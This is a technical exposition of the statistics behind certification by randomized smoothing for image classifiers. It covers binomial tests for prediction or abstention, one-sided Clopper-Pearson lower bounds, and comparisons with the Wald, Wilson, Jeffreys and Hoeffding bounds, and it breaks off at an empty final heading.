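# Binomial Tests and Clopper-Pearson Bounds in Sample-Based Robustness Certification

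## What has to be estimated from noisy samples

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier provably resistant to small, deliberate changes to its input. Most work on it concerns images. A neural network that labels photographs correctly will often change its answer when someone alters the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. Better attacks later broke many defences against adversarial examples. Smoothing is a certified defence, which means it comes with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. The proof depends on probabilities that nobody can compute exactly for a neural network, so practitioners estimate them from random samples. An unlucky sample can therefore produce a false certificate, and the statistical method must keep the chance of this small.

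### The smoothed classifier and its radius

The base classifier f can be any ordinary classifier. It takes an input x, such as an image written as a list of pixel values, and returns a class. Noise ε is added to x, with an independent draw for each pixel value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. When f is run on many copies of x, each with fresh noise, it returns some classes often and others rarely. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to output under this noise, which is the class c with the largest probability P(f(x + ε) = c). We write p_A for the probability of that class and p_B for the probability of the runner-up. Both probabilities are specific to one input and one noise level.

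Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g returns the same class for x and for every altered input x + δ, provided that the length of δ is less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

R is the certified radius. The length of δ is its Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability back to a number of standard deviations from the mean. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1, and the value grows without limit as the probability approaches 1. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.2, the radius is about 0.42. Cohen and colleagues note that a change of length 1.0 could move a single pixel by 255 brightness levels, or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each. More noise raises R directly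 through σ, but it also obscures the image and so tends to lower p_A.

The proof for two classes considers the worst base classifier consistent with what is known. Suppose we know only that f returns class c_A with probability p_A on noisy copies of x. An attacker who adds δ shifts the centre of the distribution of noisy copies by δ. Among all classifiers with the given p_A, the worst is the one that returns c_A least often on the shifted distribution. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic result about optimal statistical tests, that classifier assigns c_A to the points where the shifted density is lowest relative to the original. For two Gaussians of equal width, this ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, and it rises in that direction. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, at distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. On the shifted distribution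 it returns c_A with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. This probability exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which gives the formula for R when p_B = 1 − p_A. With more classes, the runner-up has a separate flat boundary, and R is the length of the shift at which the two classes' probabilities are equal.

p_A and p_B alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because f could be the linear classifier. The theorem assumes nothing about f, which may be a network of any size or design. It also holds when a lower bound replaces p_A and an upper bound replaces p_B. Sampling can provide such bounds but not the exact values. *Position* (2025), a critical paper on certified defences, gives the radius in this form, with confidence bounds in place of the probabilities, and rates this family of certificates as the best-performing.

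### Why nobody computes p_A exactly

p_A is the probability that a noisy copy of x falls in the region where f returns the top class. If f is a two-class linear classifier, the region's boundary is flat and p_A is Φ(d/σ), where d is the distance from x to the boundary. A neural network's boundary is not so simple, and no formula gives p_A from the network's weights. Computing p_A on a grid is also infeasible, because a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 dimensions and even two cells per dimension would require 2^150,528 cells.

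Complexity theory gives some reason to think that computing the exact probability is inherently hard. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) proves that counting the inputs on which a network violates a given property is #P-complete, meaning as hard as counting the truth assignments that satisfy a logical formula. The proof constructs a network whose violating inputs match those assignments one to one. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) had already established #P-hardness for binarized networks, whose weights and activations take only two values. These theorems concern counting on the hardest networks one can construct, not Gaussian noise around a photograph, so they support this conclusion without proving it. Recent verification work does not aim for the exact number either. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of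 Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, divide the input space and compute a guaranteed range for the probability that a network's output is safe.

Sampling avoids the geometry altogether. It only requires running f many times and counting.

### Votes as a binomial count

Fix a class before drawing any noise, say "fox". Each noisy run of f either returns "fox" or does not. The probability p of "fox" is the same in every run, because x, f and σ do not change, and the runs are independent, because the noise draws are. The number K of "fox" votes in n runs then follows the binomial distribution, the one that governs heads in n tosses of a biased coin:

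P(K = k) = C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If one records the votes for all classes together, the whole list of counts follows the multinomial distribution, which is the same thing for a die with unequal faces. The counts in that list depend on one another, since a vote for "fox" is a vote that "dog" did not get.

The count for a class is binomial only if the class is fixed beforehand. Suppose f returns "fox" and "dog" with probability one half each, and someone runs it 100 times and reports the count of whichever class came out ahead. That count is never below 50 and averages about 54, so it does not follow a binomial distribution with p = 0.5. A method that assumes it does will overestimate the leading class's probability.

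### Why the observed share gives no guarantee

Suppose that f outputs only these two classes and labels 70 of 100 noisy copies of an image "fox", a class fixed in advance. The natural estimate of p_A is 0.70, for which the formula gives a radius of 0.52σ. But the true p_A may well be 0.65, which would still produce 70 or more votes 17% of the time. The formula then gives a radius of only 0.39σ. If f is linear, its boundary is exactly that far from the image, so an attacker can change g's answer by moving the image 0.45σ towards the boundary, which is within the estimated radius of 0.52σ.

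With p_A = 0.65 and 100 noisy samples, the observed share exceeds the true probability in about 46% of repetitions, and each time the computed radius is too large. Taking more samples makes the overestimate smaller, but it still happens about half the time. If all 100 noisy copies are classified as "fox", the observed share is 1 and the formula returns an infinite radius. When p_A = 0.98, this happens 13% of the time, although the true radius is about 2.05σ.

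An approximate margin of error is not enough for certification. The textbook normal approximation, for instance, gives a margin of zero when the vote is unanimous. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) warns that approximate intervals can overestimate the radius when probabilities are extreme or samples are few, and that only exact intervals guarantee the radius.

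### Confidence bounds

A lower confidence bound is computed from the count by a rule fixed in advance. If we repeated the whole sampling many times with fresh noise, the bound would vary, but it would lie at or below the true probability in at least a fraction 1 − α of the repetitions. The actual fraction, for a given true probability, is called the coverage. Because votes come in whole numbers, an exact rule usually cannot achieve coverage of exactly 1 − α, so its coverage is somewhat higher.

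For 70 votes out of 100 and α = 0.001, the exact Clopper-Pearson lower bound is about 0.54. Using this bound instead of the observed vote share of 0.70 reduces the radius from 0.52σ to 0.11σ. Most of this drop is due to the small sample, because with 70,000 votes out of 100,000 the bound gives 0.51σ. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, puts the usual sample size at 100,000 runs of the classifier for every input.

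Confidence statements can also be two-sided, with both a lower and an upper limit on the true value. The radius needs only the lower limit on p_A, because the runner-up's probability cannot exceed 1 − p_A, the total for all other classes. A one-sided bound assigns all of α to that lower limit.

The choice of the Clopper-Pearson interval goes back to *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018), which introduced smoothing as a certified defence under the name PixelDP. Its proof comes from differential privacy, a theory that limits how much one record in a database can affect a randomized output. The PixelDP classifier averaged the scores that a network gives to each class. Lecuyer and colleagues bounded these averages with Hoeffding's inequality or empirical Bernstein bounds, which hold for any quantity between 0 and 1.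 In an appendix, they also tried a cruder method that scores the winning class 1 and the rest 0, so that the average score becomes a share of votes and the tighter Clopper-Pearson interval applies. Certified accuracy rose, partly because of the interval and partly because votes push the class averages further apart. Cohen and colleagues adopted the interval for their own vote counts, and their new proof yields a larger radius than the one from differential privacy.

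### Tests and p-values

A lower bound gives a minimum value for p, but a statistical test is enough when we only need to know whether one class is really more likely than the other. The test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the data may refute, for example that "fox" and "dog" are equally likely, so p = 0.5. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. We reject the null hypothesis if the p-value is at most α, a threshold chosen beforehand.

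Which vote counts are extreme depends on the alternative hypothesis. A one-sided test of the claim that "fox" has no majority treats only high counts as extreme, and the probability of 70 or more votes from a fair coin is about 0.00004. A two-sided test of an exact tie covers a lead in either direction, so it adds the probability of 30 or fewer votes, for a total of about 0.00008. Both values are far below 0.001. A large p-value would have meant that 100 runs are too few to tell whether either class leads, not that the classes are tied.

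NIST's *Product and Process Comparisons*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute, explains that a test rejects a value exactly when the matching confidence interval excludes it. The bound of 0.54 excludes 0.5, which agrees with the tiny one-sided p-value. By contrast, in an example from the chapter, 13% of a sample of 200 items are defective, but the one-sided 95% lower bound is only 0.0958, so the data do not refute the claim that the true rate is at most 10%.

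### What α is a probability over

Only the noise is random. The image, f, σ and the true p_A are all fixed, although p_A is unknown. An error rate of α = 0.001 means that, for this image, at most one run of the procedure in a thousand would end in a false statement. It does not mean that one image in a thousand is fragile, or that an attack succeeds once in a thousand tries. Cohen and colleagues accordingly state their guarantees as probabilities over the randomness in the procedure. *Double Down on Defense* (August 2026), which certifies perceptual hashes (fingerprints for recognising known images), likewise defines its 1 − α probability over the samples used for certification.

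The radius already covers every δ of the permitted length, so the calculation does not need to model an attacker. Lecuyer and colleagues note that an attacker could still raise the chance of a false certificate by submitting the same altered input many times and waiting for an unlucky draw, or by gaining control of the source of randomness.

### Prediction and certification

Cohen and colleagues use separate procedures for prediction and certification. PREDICT estimates which class g returns at x. It counts the classes assigned to n noisy copies of x and returns the most frequent one if a two-sided binomial test rejects a tie with the runner-up. Otherwise it abstains. CERTIFY also computes a radius. It picks a candidate class from a small first batch of samples, then uses a larger second batch to compute a one-sided Clopper-Pearson lower bound on that class's probability. If the bound exceeds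 one half, CERTIFY returns the class and its radius; otherwise it abstains.

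## The two-sided binomial test for predicting or abstaining

PREDICT's binomial test uses only the two largest vote counts from the n noisy copies, n_A for the leading class and n_B for the runner-up. The null hypothesis is that n_A is the number of heads in n_A + n_B tosses of a fair coin. PREDICT returns the leading class only if the two-sided p-value is at most α.

Cohen and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that, with probability at least 1 − α over the noise, PREDICT either abstains or returns g(x). This guarantee does not depend on the true label, so it still holds when g misclassifies an image and PREDICT returns the same wrong answer. Abstaining never counts as an error, so a procedure that always abstained would also satisfy the proposition. How often PREDICT answers depends on n and on how far apart the probabilities of the leading classes are under the noise.

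### Why only the two largest counts matter

The class g(x) need not have a majority. To return "fox", PREDICT needs evidence that "fox" is more likely than every other class. We can first compare it with one fixed rival, "dog". Votes for "cat" don't help determine which of the two is more likely. Each vote for either "fox" or "dog" is for "fox" with probability p_fox/(p_fox + p_dog), independently of the others. This probability is one half exactly when the two classes are equally likely, so the null hypothesis is that these votes behave like flips of a fair coin, however small a share of all votes the two classes have together.

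A leading class that passes the test against the runner-up would also pass it against every other class. If the leader has *a* votes and another class has *b*, the one-sided p-value is the probability that a fair coin shows at least *a* heads in *a* + *b* tosses. If the other class has fewer votes, there are fewer tosses, so the p-value is smaller.

Suppose 100 runs give 30 votes for "fox", 5 for "dog" and 65 scattered over other classes, none with more than 5. The two-sided p-value for 30 heads in 35 tosses is about 0.00002, so PREDICT returns "fox" even though it received less than a third of the votes. CERTIFY, which requires a majority, would abstain.

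The test comes from *Rank Verification for Exponential Families*, in which Hung and Fithian (2016) studied when the winner of a noisy comparison is really the best. Their opening example is a 2016 poll of 890 Iowa Republicans, in which Donald Trump had about 276 votes, Ted Cruz 214, and eleven other options the rest. A two-sided binomial test on the 490 votes for the two leaders gives a p-value of 0.006. Trump's lead is therefore significant at α = 0.05, but at the α of 0.001 usual in smoothing, PREDICT would abstain.

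The lead that the test requires grows with the square root of n_A + n_B. An older method, published by Gupta and Nagel in 1967, sets the required lead using only the total number of votes and the number of classes. Because that lead must cover the worst case, in which two classes share all the votes, it is larger than necessary when votes are spread out. Hung and Fithian compare the two methods for a poll of 50 people in which one candidate has 30% support and nine others split the rest evenly. Their test identifies the leader about 30% of the time, and the older method does so about 10% of the time.

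### How many votes it takes

A two-sided p-value has more than one definition. One doubles the smaller tail probability, and another adds up the probabilities of all outcomes no more likely than the one observed. These can differ when the null hypothesis is that the probability of heads is, say, 0.3. They agree for a fair coin because the distribution is symmetric. The p-value is then twice the probability of n_A or more heads, or 1 if the two counts are equal.

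Cohen and colleagues compute the p-value with SciPy's binom_test. SciPy deprecated that function in version 1.10.0 and announced its removal for version 1.12.0. Its replacement, *binomtest*, takes the same count, number of trials and null probability, and is also two-sided by default. A message on the SciPy-Dev mailing list explains that the old function returned the p-value itself, whereas the new one returns an object that contains it, so the current call is binomtest(n_A, n_A + n_B, 0.5).pvalue.

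At α = 0.001, a unanimous vote needs at least 11 samples, because 11 matching votes give a p-value of 2 × (1/2)¹¹, or 0.00098, while 10 give 0.00195. When two classes share 100 votes, the leader needs 67, which gives a p-value of 0.0009, while 66 gives 0.0018. The required share falls to about 55% of 1,000 votes and just under 52% of 10,000.

More samples therefore help most when the vote is close. If f returns only "fox" and "dog", with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, PREDICT returns a class in about 9% of runs at n = 100 and in about 99.9% at n = 1,000.

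### The error rate with two classes

PREDICT picks the leading class and tests it on the same votes, so its count tends to be too high, as in the earlier example of an even split between "fox" and "dog". The two-sided test allows for this, which is easy to see with two classes.

Let "fox" be the more likely class. With n = 100, PREDICT returns "dog" only if "dog" gets 67 or more votes. Each vote goes to "dog" with probability below one half, so the probability of this is less than 0.00044, the probability of getting 67 or more heads in 100 flips of a fair coin. For any n, the two-sided test allots α/2 to each tail, and only one tail contains wrong answers, so PREDICT returns the wrong class with probability at most α/2.

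The error comes close to this limit only when the two classes are nearly tied. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and n = 100, PREDICT returns the less likely class about 4 times in 100 million.

When two classes are exactly tied, neither is more likely, so announcing either one is an error and both tails of the test contain errors. At a tie, PREDICT announces a class with probability 0.00087 at n = 100, and with probability at most α at any n. A one-sided test at the same α would accept a leader with 66 votes, so at a tie it would announce a class in 0.18% of runs, nearly twice the permitted rate. Cohen and colleagues leave g undefined at exact ties, but a test that is valid at a tie is also safe arbitrarily close to one.

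A two-sided test formally rejects only the hypothesis that the two probabilities are equal, but PREDICT's output also implies which is larger. Sood (2024), in *Selective inference is easier with p-values*, examines the same step for two Gaussian samples. A researcher finds a significant difference between two means with a two-sided test, then claims that the population with the larger sample mean also has the larger true mean. The researcher has in effect chosen a one-sided test after seeing the data, but the claim is valid because halving that test's error rate to α/2 corrects for the choice.

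Sood also shows that an uncorrected one-sided test is enough if the claim is only that the winner's mean is at least as large as the other's. By the same reasoning, a one-sided test would satisfy Proposition 1 for two classes if no answer counts as wrong at a tie. This would save one vote in a hundred. The reasoning does not extend to many classes because it requires that a wrong class lead at most half the time. When many classes have similar probabilities, the wrong ones together can lead far more often.

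### Why many classes do not multiply the error

ImageNet, a standard large collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes, so 999 of them are possible wrong answers. Suppose again that "fox" is the most likely class. PREDICT returns "dog" only if "dog" passes the test against the runner-up. "Fox" has no more votes than the runner-up, so "dog" also passes against "fox". The two-class argument applies to this fixed pair, so the probability that "dog" passes against "fox" is at most α/2.

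The simplest way to cover all the wrong classes is a union bound, which adds their separate error probabilities. At α = 0.001, the total for 999 wrong classes is 999 × 0.0005, or almost one half. To reduce it to 0.001, PREDICT would need to require a p-value of at most about 0.000002. The leader would then need 74 of 100 votes instead of 67, or 20 unanimous votes instead of 11, and PREDICT would abstain more often.

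The union bound is wasteful because only one class can lead in any one sample. Hung and Fithian use this fact by splitting the error according to which wrong class leads:

P(wrong answer) = Σ P(j leads) × P(PREDICT returns j, given that j leads),

where the sum runs over all wrong classes j. If each conditional probability is at most α, the whole sum is at most α times the probability that some wrong class leads. The number of classes does not make this larger than α. With L classes, the most likely one leads with probability at least 1/L, so the bound is in fact α(1 − 1/L).

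We still have to show that the conditional probability is at most α. Suppose that "dog" leads although "fox" is more likely. Fix the combined number of votes for the two, say m, and the counts of all other classes. If the two were equally likely, the number of "dog" votes would follow the distribution of heads in m fair tosses. "Dog" can lead only if it has at least half of the m votes. Conditioning on "dog" leading therefore removes the lower half of the distribution and doubles every remaining probability, so a tail that had probability α/2 now has probability α. The two-sided p-value includes this factor of two.

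If there is a third class, "dog" must beat that class as well, so each rival has its own p-value, calculated from the samples in which "dog" leads. Hung and Fithian prove that the p-value against the runner-up is the largest of these. Their proof uses the fact that an even split of votes can arise in more orders than an uneven one. Since "fox" is one of the rivals, the p-value that PREDICT uses is at least as large as the one against "fox", so it falls below α no more often.

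### Whether Proposition 1 survives its weak premise

Cohen and colleagues prove Proposition 1 by bounding the probability that PREDICT returns a wrong class. This happens only if a wrong class leads and the test does not abstain. The probability of both is the probability that a wrong class leads times the probability that the test does not abstain given that a wrong class leads. The first factor is at most 1, so the product is at most the second factor. They cite Hung and Fithian for the claim that the second factor is "exactly α". The earlier steps are elementary, so the proof's validity depends on this claim.

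The word "exactly" is wrong for PREDICT because votes come in whole numbers, so the p-value jumps from one count to the next. Hung and Fithian get an exact level by assuming that the test is randomised at the threshold, rejecting at a borderline count with a suitably chosen probability. PREDICT does not randomise. With n = 10 and α = 0.001, it always abstains, so the conditional probability is 0. With n = 100 and two nearly tied classes, the probability is about 0.00087, and it is smaller when the classes are further apart. The proof needs only "at most α", so this mistake alone does not invalidate it.

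Ties are a more serious matter. Sood reports two errors in how Hung and Fithian treat them. One is in their suggestion to run the test at the higher level αL/(L − 1), which they base on their bound of α(1 − 1/L). For ten classes, this raises the level from 0.05 to 0.056. In Sood's counterexample, two means are equal and all the others are far below. The original test then already makes a false claim with probability exactly α, so its level cannot be raised. The results differ because Hung and Fithian arbitrarily mark one of the tied classes as the best and do not count announcing that class as an error. PREDICT never uses the higher level, so Proposition 1 is unaffected.

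Sood also objects to the conditional claim. The factor of two in the argument above is correct when two classes tie for the lead, because a random choice between them selects each half the time. When three classes tie, each is selected only a third of the time, so a given class leads less often than the argument assumes and its conditional error is higher.

His example has three classes with independent counts, each the number of heads in four fair tosses. Suppose classes 1 and 2 have four heads in total and class 3 has two. Class 1 leads outright if it has three or four heads, and all three classes tie if it has two. Hung and Fithian's argument gives a probability of 1/2 that class 1 leads, but the correct probability is 29/70. Comparing class 1 with class 2 at a nominal level of 10% therefore gives a false rejection in about 12% of the cases in which class 1 leads.

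This example uses a fixed rival, class 2, whereas the full procedure compares the leader with the runner-up. If class 1 has three heads, then class 2 has one and class 3 has two, so class 3 is the runner-up. The evidence against class 3 is much weaker, and the full procedure rejects in under 1% of the cases in which class 1 leads. The example refutes a step in the published proof, but it does not show that the final test makes too many errors.

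For PREDICT, a direct argument closes the gap. A tie for first place always gives a p-value of 1, so PREDICT abstains however the tie is broken, and we can assume that ties are broken at random. Let j be a wrong class, let m be the combined votes for j and the most likely class, and let M be the largest count among the remaining classes. Conditional on m and all the remaining counts, the number of votes for j follows a binomial distribution with m trials and a success probability of at most one half.

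Suppose first that M is less than m/2, so a three-way tie for the lead is impossible. If the coin is fair, j leads with probability exactly one half. PREDICT returns j only if j passes the test against the most likely class, which happens with probability at most α/2. Given that j leads, the probability that PREDICT returns j is therefore at most (α/2)/(1/2) = α. If the coin is biased against j, large counts for j are rarer even among the samples in which j leads, so this conditional probability is lower.

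Now suppose that M is at least m/2, which includes Sood's three-way ties. PREDICT can return j only if j has more than M votes, and the runner-up then has exactly M. The test therefore uses at least 2M + 1 tosses. In 2M + 1 fair tosses, the probability of more than M heads is one half, and the probability of a count high enough to pass the test is at most α/2. So, given more than M heads, the probability of passing is at most α. The actual count for j comes from at most 2M tosses of a coin that is fair or biased against j. Given a count above M, having fewer tosses and any bias against j both make very high counts less likely, so the conditional probability of passing is still at most α.

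The conditional probability is thus at most α for every wrong class, regardless of ties and without a randomised threshold. Proposition 1 is true as stated, although its published proof cites a theorem whose proof has a gap. The argument also covers an exact tie between the most likely classes, in which case the total probability that PREDICT announces one of them is at most α.

### Abstention on ImageNet

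Cohen and colleagues ran PREDICT on ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001. They call an answer correct if it matches the true label, and accurate if it matches g(x). Since nobody can compute g(x) exactly, they approximated it by the most frequent class among 100,000 noisy copies of the input.

| Noisy copies per image | Accurate and correct | Accurate but incorrect | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
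| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

The rate of inaccurate answers rounds to zero in every row, as expected from Proposition 1. The appendix text gives the abstention rate at n = 10,000 as 4%, but the accompanying table and the main text both give 1%. The 4% rate is for n = 1,000.

At n = 10,000, PREDICT returns a wrong label for 30% of the images, almost always because g itself is wrong rather than because of sampling error. A stricter α would not help with g's errors, and only a better base classifier or a different noise level would.

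Going from 100 to 10,000 samples reduces abstentions by 11 percentage points, of which 7 become incorrect answers and 4 become correct ones. g is wrong more often on images where the vote is close, so the 12% abstention rate at n = 100 lowers accuracy by less than 12 points. When PREDICT does answer, it is correct about 74% of the time at n = 100 and about 70% at n = 10,000. Cohen and colleagues conclude that 100 samples are enough in practice. A prediction then takes 0.15 seconds on their hardware, against 15 seconds with 10,000 samples. If an application needs the four points of accuracy, 1,000 samples recover three of them with ten times the computation.

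### How an attacker can force PREDICT to abstain

These abstention rates are for ordinary photographs. An attacker can make abstention much more common without leaving the certified radius, because the top class may lead by only a very small margin there. Cohen and colleagues describe an attack with δ slightly shorter than R, chosen so that f returns the top class with probability just over one half and the runner-up with probability just under it. This leaves g's answer unchanged, but the vote is so close that PREDICT usually abstains.

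For a linear base classifier with two classes, σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.64. An attack of length 0.6 towards the boundary reduces the top class's probability from 0.9 to 0.53. With 100 samples, PREDICT then abstains in more than 99% of runs. It still returns the wrong class with probability at most α/2, because Proposition 1 also applies at x + δ. An attacker can therefore cause abstentions, which could matter in a system that has to act on every image.

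Taking more samples shrinks the range of attacks that make PREDICT abstain but does not eliminate it. With 10,000 samples, PREDICT answers correctly in more than 99.9% of runs after the same attack, but an attack of length 0.64 would again make it abstain almost every time.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the top class leads by some margin. For two classes, the formula for the worst base classifier in the previous section gives a radius of σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(q)) within which the top class's probability stays at or above q. At n = 100 and α = 0.001, q must be about 0.8 for PREDICT to answer in 99.9% of runs, which reduces the radius in this example from 0.64 to 0.22. At n = 10,000, a q of about 0.53 is enough, and the radius is 0.60.

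## The one-sided Clopper-Pearson lower bound

The radius formula requires a lower bound on p_A. CERTIFY computes it from k, the number of votes for its candidate class, and n, the number of runs in its second batch. Because the first batch fixed the candidate, k follows a binomial distribution with success probability p, the candidate's true probability under noise.

The method is much older than smoothing. *The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (Clopper and Pearson, 1934) describes limits for a proportion that are correct in a specified percentage of repeated samples, and gives charts for finding them.

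### Inverting a one-sided test

Suppose again that f labels 70 of 100 noisy copies "fox", and consider the possible values of p one at a time. If p were 0.5, the probability of 70 or more votes would be 0.00004. If p were 0.54, it would be 0.0008. A one-sided test at α = 0.001 rejects both values. At p = 0.55 the probability is 0.0015, so the test does not reject 0.55. The changeover comes at 0.5434, which is the Clopper-Pearson lower bound. In general,

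L(k) = the smallest p for which P(K ≥ k) > α.

For k > 0, L(k) is the lower end of these values but not one of them, because the probability at L(k) equals α. If k = 0, then P(K ≥ 0) = 1 for every p, so the test rejects nothing and the bound is 0.

The test rejects every value of p below L(k) and none above it, because a larger p makes high counts more likely. We can see this by drawing a number uniformly at random between 0 and 1 for each run and counting a vote whenever the number is at most p. The count then has the right binomial distribution, and raising p can add votes but never remove any.

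CERTIFY returns a class only if L(k) exceeds 1/2, which amounts to testing the hypothesis that p ≤ 1/2. High counts are most likely under this hypothesis when p = 1/2, so the test rejects the whole hypothesis if it rejects p = 1/2, which happens when L(k) ≥ 1/2. L(k) can equal 1/2 only if α is a whole number divided by 2ⁿ, because every tail probability for n fair coin flips has that form. The usual α of 0.001 does not, so the test rejects exactly when L(k) exceeds 1/2. At this α, CERTIFY needs 66 votes out of 100, or 10 unanimous votes, one fewer than PREDICT needs in each case when only two classes receive votes.

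### The beta-quantile formula

The same random numbers lead to a formula for the bound. At least k of the n numbers are at most p exactly when the k-th smallest of them is at most p. The k-th smallest of n such numbers follows the beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, so P(K ≥ k) is the probability that this beta variable is at most p. Setting it equal to α gives

L(k) = Beta⁻¹(α; k, n − k + 1),

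where Beta⁻¹(α; a, b) is the α-quantile, the value below which a beta variable with parameters a and b falls with probability α. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, uses this identity to replace a search over p with a quantile that standard statistical software supplies. There is no beta distribution with first parameter 0, so code must set the bound to 0 separately when k = 0.

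If the vote is unanimous, P(K ≥ n) is pⁿ, so the bound is α^(1/n). For 100 votes out of 100 and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.933. If only one of the n votes is for the class, the bound is 1 − (1 − α)^(1/n).

Thulin also derives an approximation that shows how the bound differs from the textbook one. Write p̂ for the observed share k/n and z for the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α, which is 3.09 for α = 0.001. Then

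L(k) ≈ p̂ − z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) − [(2p̂ − 1)z² + 1 + p̂]/(3n).

The first two terms are the textbook normal approximation. The last term lowers the bound when p̂ is above one half, because the binomial distribution is then skewed. For 70 votes out of 100, the full approximation gives 0.540, and the exact value is 0.543.

### Why coverage is at least 1 − α

Fix the true probability p, and let c be the smallest count for which P(K ≥ c) ≤ α. If no count up to n qualifies, set c = n + 1, which K can never reach. The bound is wrong only if L(K) > p. In that case the test rejects p at the observed count k, which means that P(K ≥ k) ≤ α, so k is at least c. Therefore

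P(L(K) > p) ≤ P(K ≥ c) ≤ α.

This holds for every p and every n, however small. It assumes only that the count is binomial, which is true by design in smoothing. Thulin remarks that the binomial assumption is often literally true, whereas continuous distributions usually only approximate the data.

A similar argument shows that no valid rule can give a bound above L(k) for any k if it uses only the count and never lowers the bound when the count rises. Suppose such a rule gave a bound ℓ(k) above L(k) for some k, and choose a true probability p between the two. Since p is above L(k), a count of k or more has probability greater than α. For all those counts the rule's bound is at least ℓ(k), which is above p, so the rule is wrong with probability greater than α and is not valid.

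### The factor of two in the code

In Python, the statsmodels library computes the bound with this call:

`proportion_confint(k, n, alpha=2*alpha, method="beta")[0]`

The function returns a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval, and `[0]` selects its lower end. The interval divides its error rate equally between the two ends. If the caller passes 2α, each end gets α, so the lower end is the one-sided bound at α. The full interval is only guaranteed coverage of at least 1 − 2α, but CERTIFY never uses the upper end.

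Someone who forgets the factor and passes α gets a lower bound at α/2. The certificate remains valid but is weaker than necessary. For 70 votes out of 100 and α = 0.001, the bound drops from 0.543 to 0.533 and the radius from 0.109σ to 0.084σ, a loss of nearly a quarter. CERTIFY would also need 67 votes out of 100 instead of 66 to avoid abstaining. The loss is much smaller for larger samples. For 99,000 votes out of 100,000, the bound falls from 0.98899 to 0.98892, and the radius of 2.29σ shrinks by only about 0.002σ.

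The opposite mistake, passing 2α to a function that already computes a one-sided bound, is worse because it doubles the permitted error rate without any sign in the output.

### Other bounds on the same counts

Four other lower bounds are common:

- Hoeffding's bound is p̂ − √(ln(1/α)/(2n)). Like Clopper-Pearson, it is valid for every p.
- The Wald bound is the textbook approximation, p̂ − z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).
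- The Wilson bound is the p that solves p̂ − p = z√(p(1 − p)/n). It computes the standard error from the value under test instead of the observed share.
- The Jeffreys bound is Beta⁻¹(α; k + ½, n − k + ½). It comes from a Bayesian calculation that starts from a beta distribution with both parameters equal to ½.

With n = 100 and α = 0.001, they compare as follows.

| Lower bound | 70 votes | 99 votes | 100 votes |
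|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.514 | 0.804 | 0.814 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.543 | 0.911 | 0.933 |
| Wilson | 0.546 | 0.895 | 0.913 |
| Jeffreys | 0.549 | 0.922 | 0.947 |
| Wald | 0.558 | 0.959 | 1 |

Hoeffding's bound subtracts the same amount from every observed share, even though the count varies much less when p is close to 1. Voráček notes that the width of a good interval shrinks in proportion to √(p(1 − p)), until so few dissenting votes are expected that the width depends only on ln(1/α)/n. Hoeffding's bound remains looser for confident classifiers even with many samples. For 99,000 votes out of 100,000, it gives a lower bound of 0.984 and a radius of 2.15σ, while Clopper-Pearson gives 0.989 and 2.29σ.

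The Wald bound is too high at all three counts. If the true probability is 0.558, f gives "fox" 70 or more votes in 0.25% of repetitions, two and a half times the permitted error rate, and the Wald bound is above 0.558 in each of them. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) shows that larger samples do not reliably solve the problem. For a true proportion of 0.005, the coverage of the two-sided 95% Wald interval climbs to 0.945 at n = 591 and then drops to 0.792 at n = 592. By symmetry, the same happens at 0.995, a plausible value of p_A. Almost all of the errors there are lower limits that are too high, which produce false certificates. Coverage drops because the lower limit for a count with one dissenting vote is just below 0.995 at n = 591 and just above it at n = 592.

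The Jeffreys bound is closer to the exact one but still fails when the vote count is near n. If the true probability is 0.947, all 100 votes agree with probability 0.0043, and the resulting bound of 0.9474 is too high. The error rate is therefore over four times α. Brown and colleagues note such dips in coverage near 0 and 1, and their modified interval uses the Clopper-Pearson limit for a unanimous vote. This does not fully restore the guarantee. At p = 0.921, the Jeffreys bound for 99 votes is also too high, and the error rate is still about 0.0026.

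Brown and colleagues report that the coverage of the two-sided 95% Wilson interval falls to 0.838 in large samples when p = 0.1765/n, because a single vote moves the lower limit above p. This does not matter for certification, since nobody tries to certify a class with so few votes. When p is near 1, the one-sided Wilson lower bound is conservative, and for 99 or 100 votes out of 100 it is even lower than the exact Clopper-Pearson bound. Using it would give up the coverage guarantee and also reduce the certified radius on the images classified with the most confidence. Thulin leaves the one-sided Wald and Wilson bounds out of his comparison because Cai (2005) had found that they perform very poorly.

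### Guaranteed coverage and average coverage

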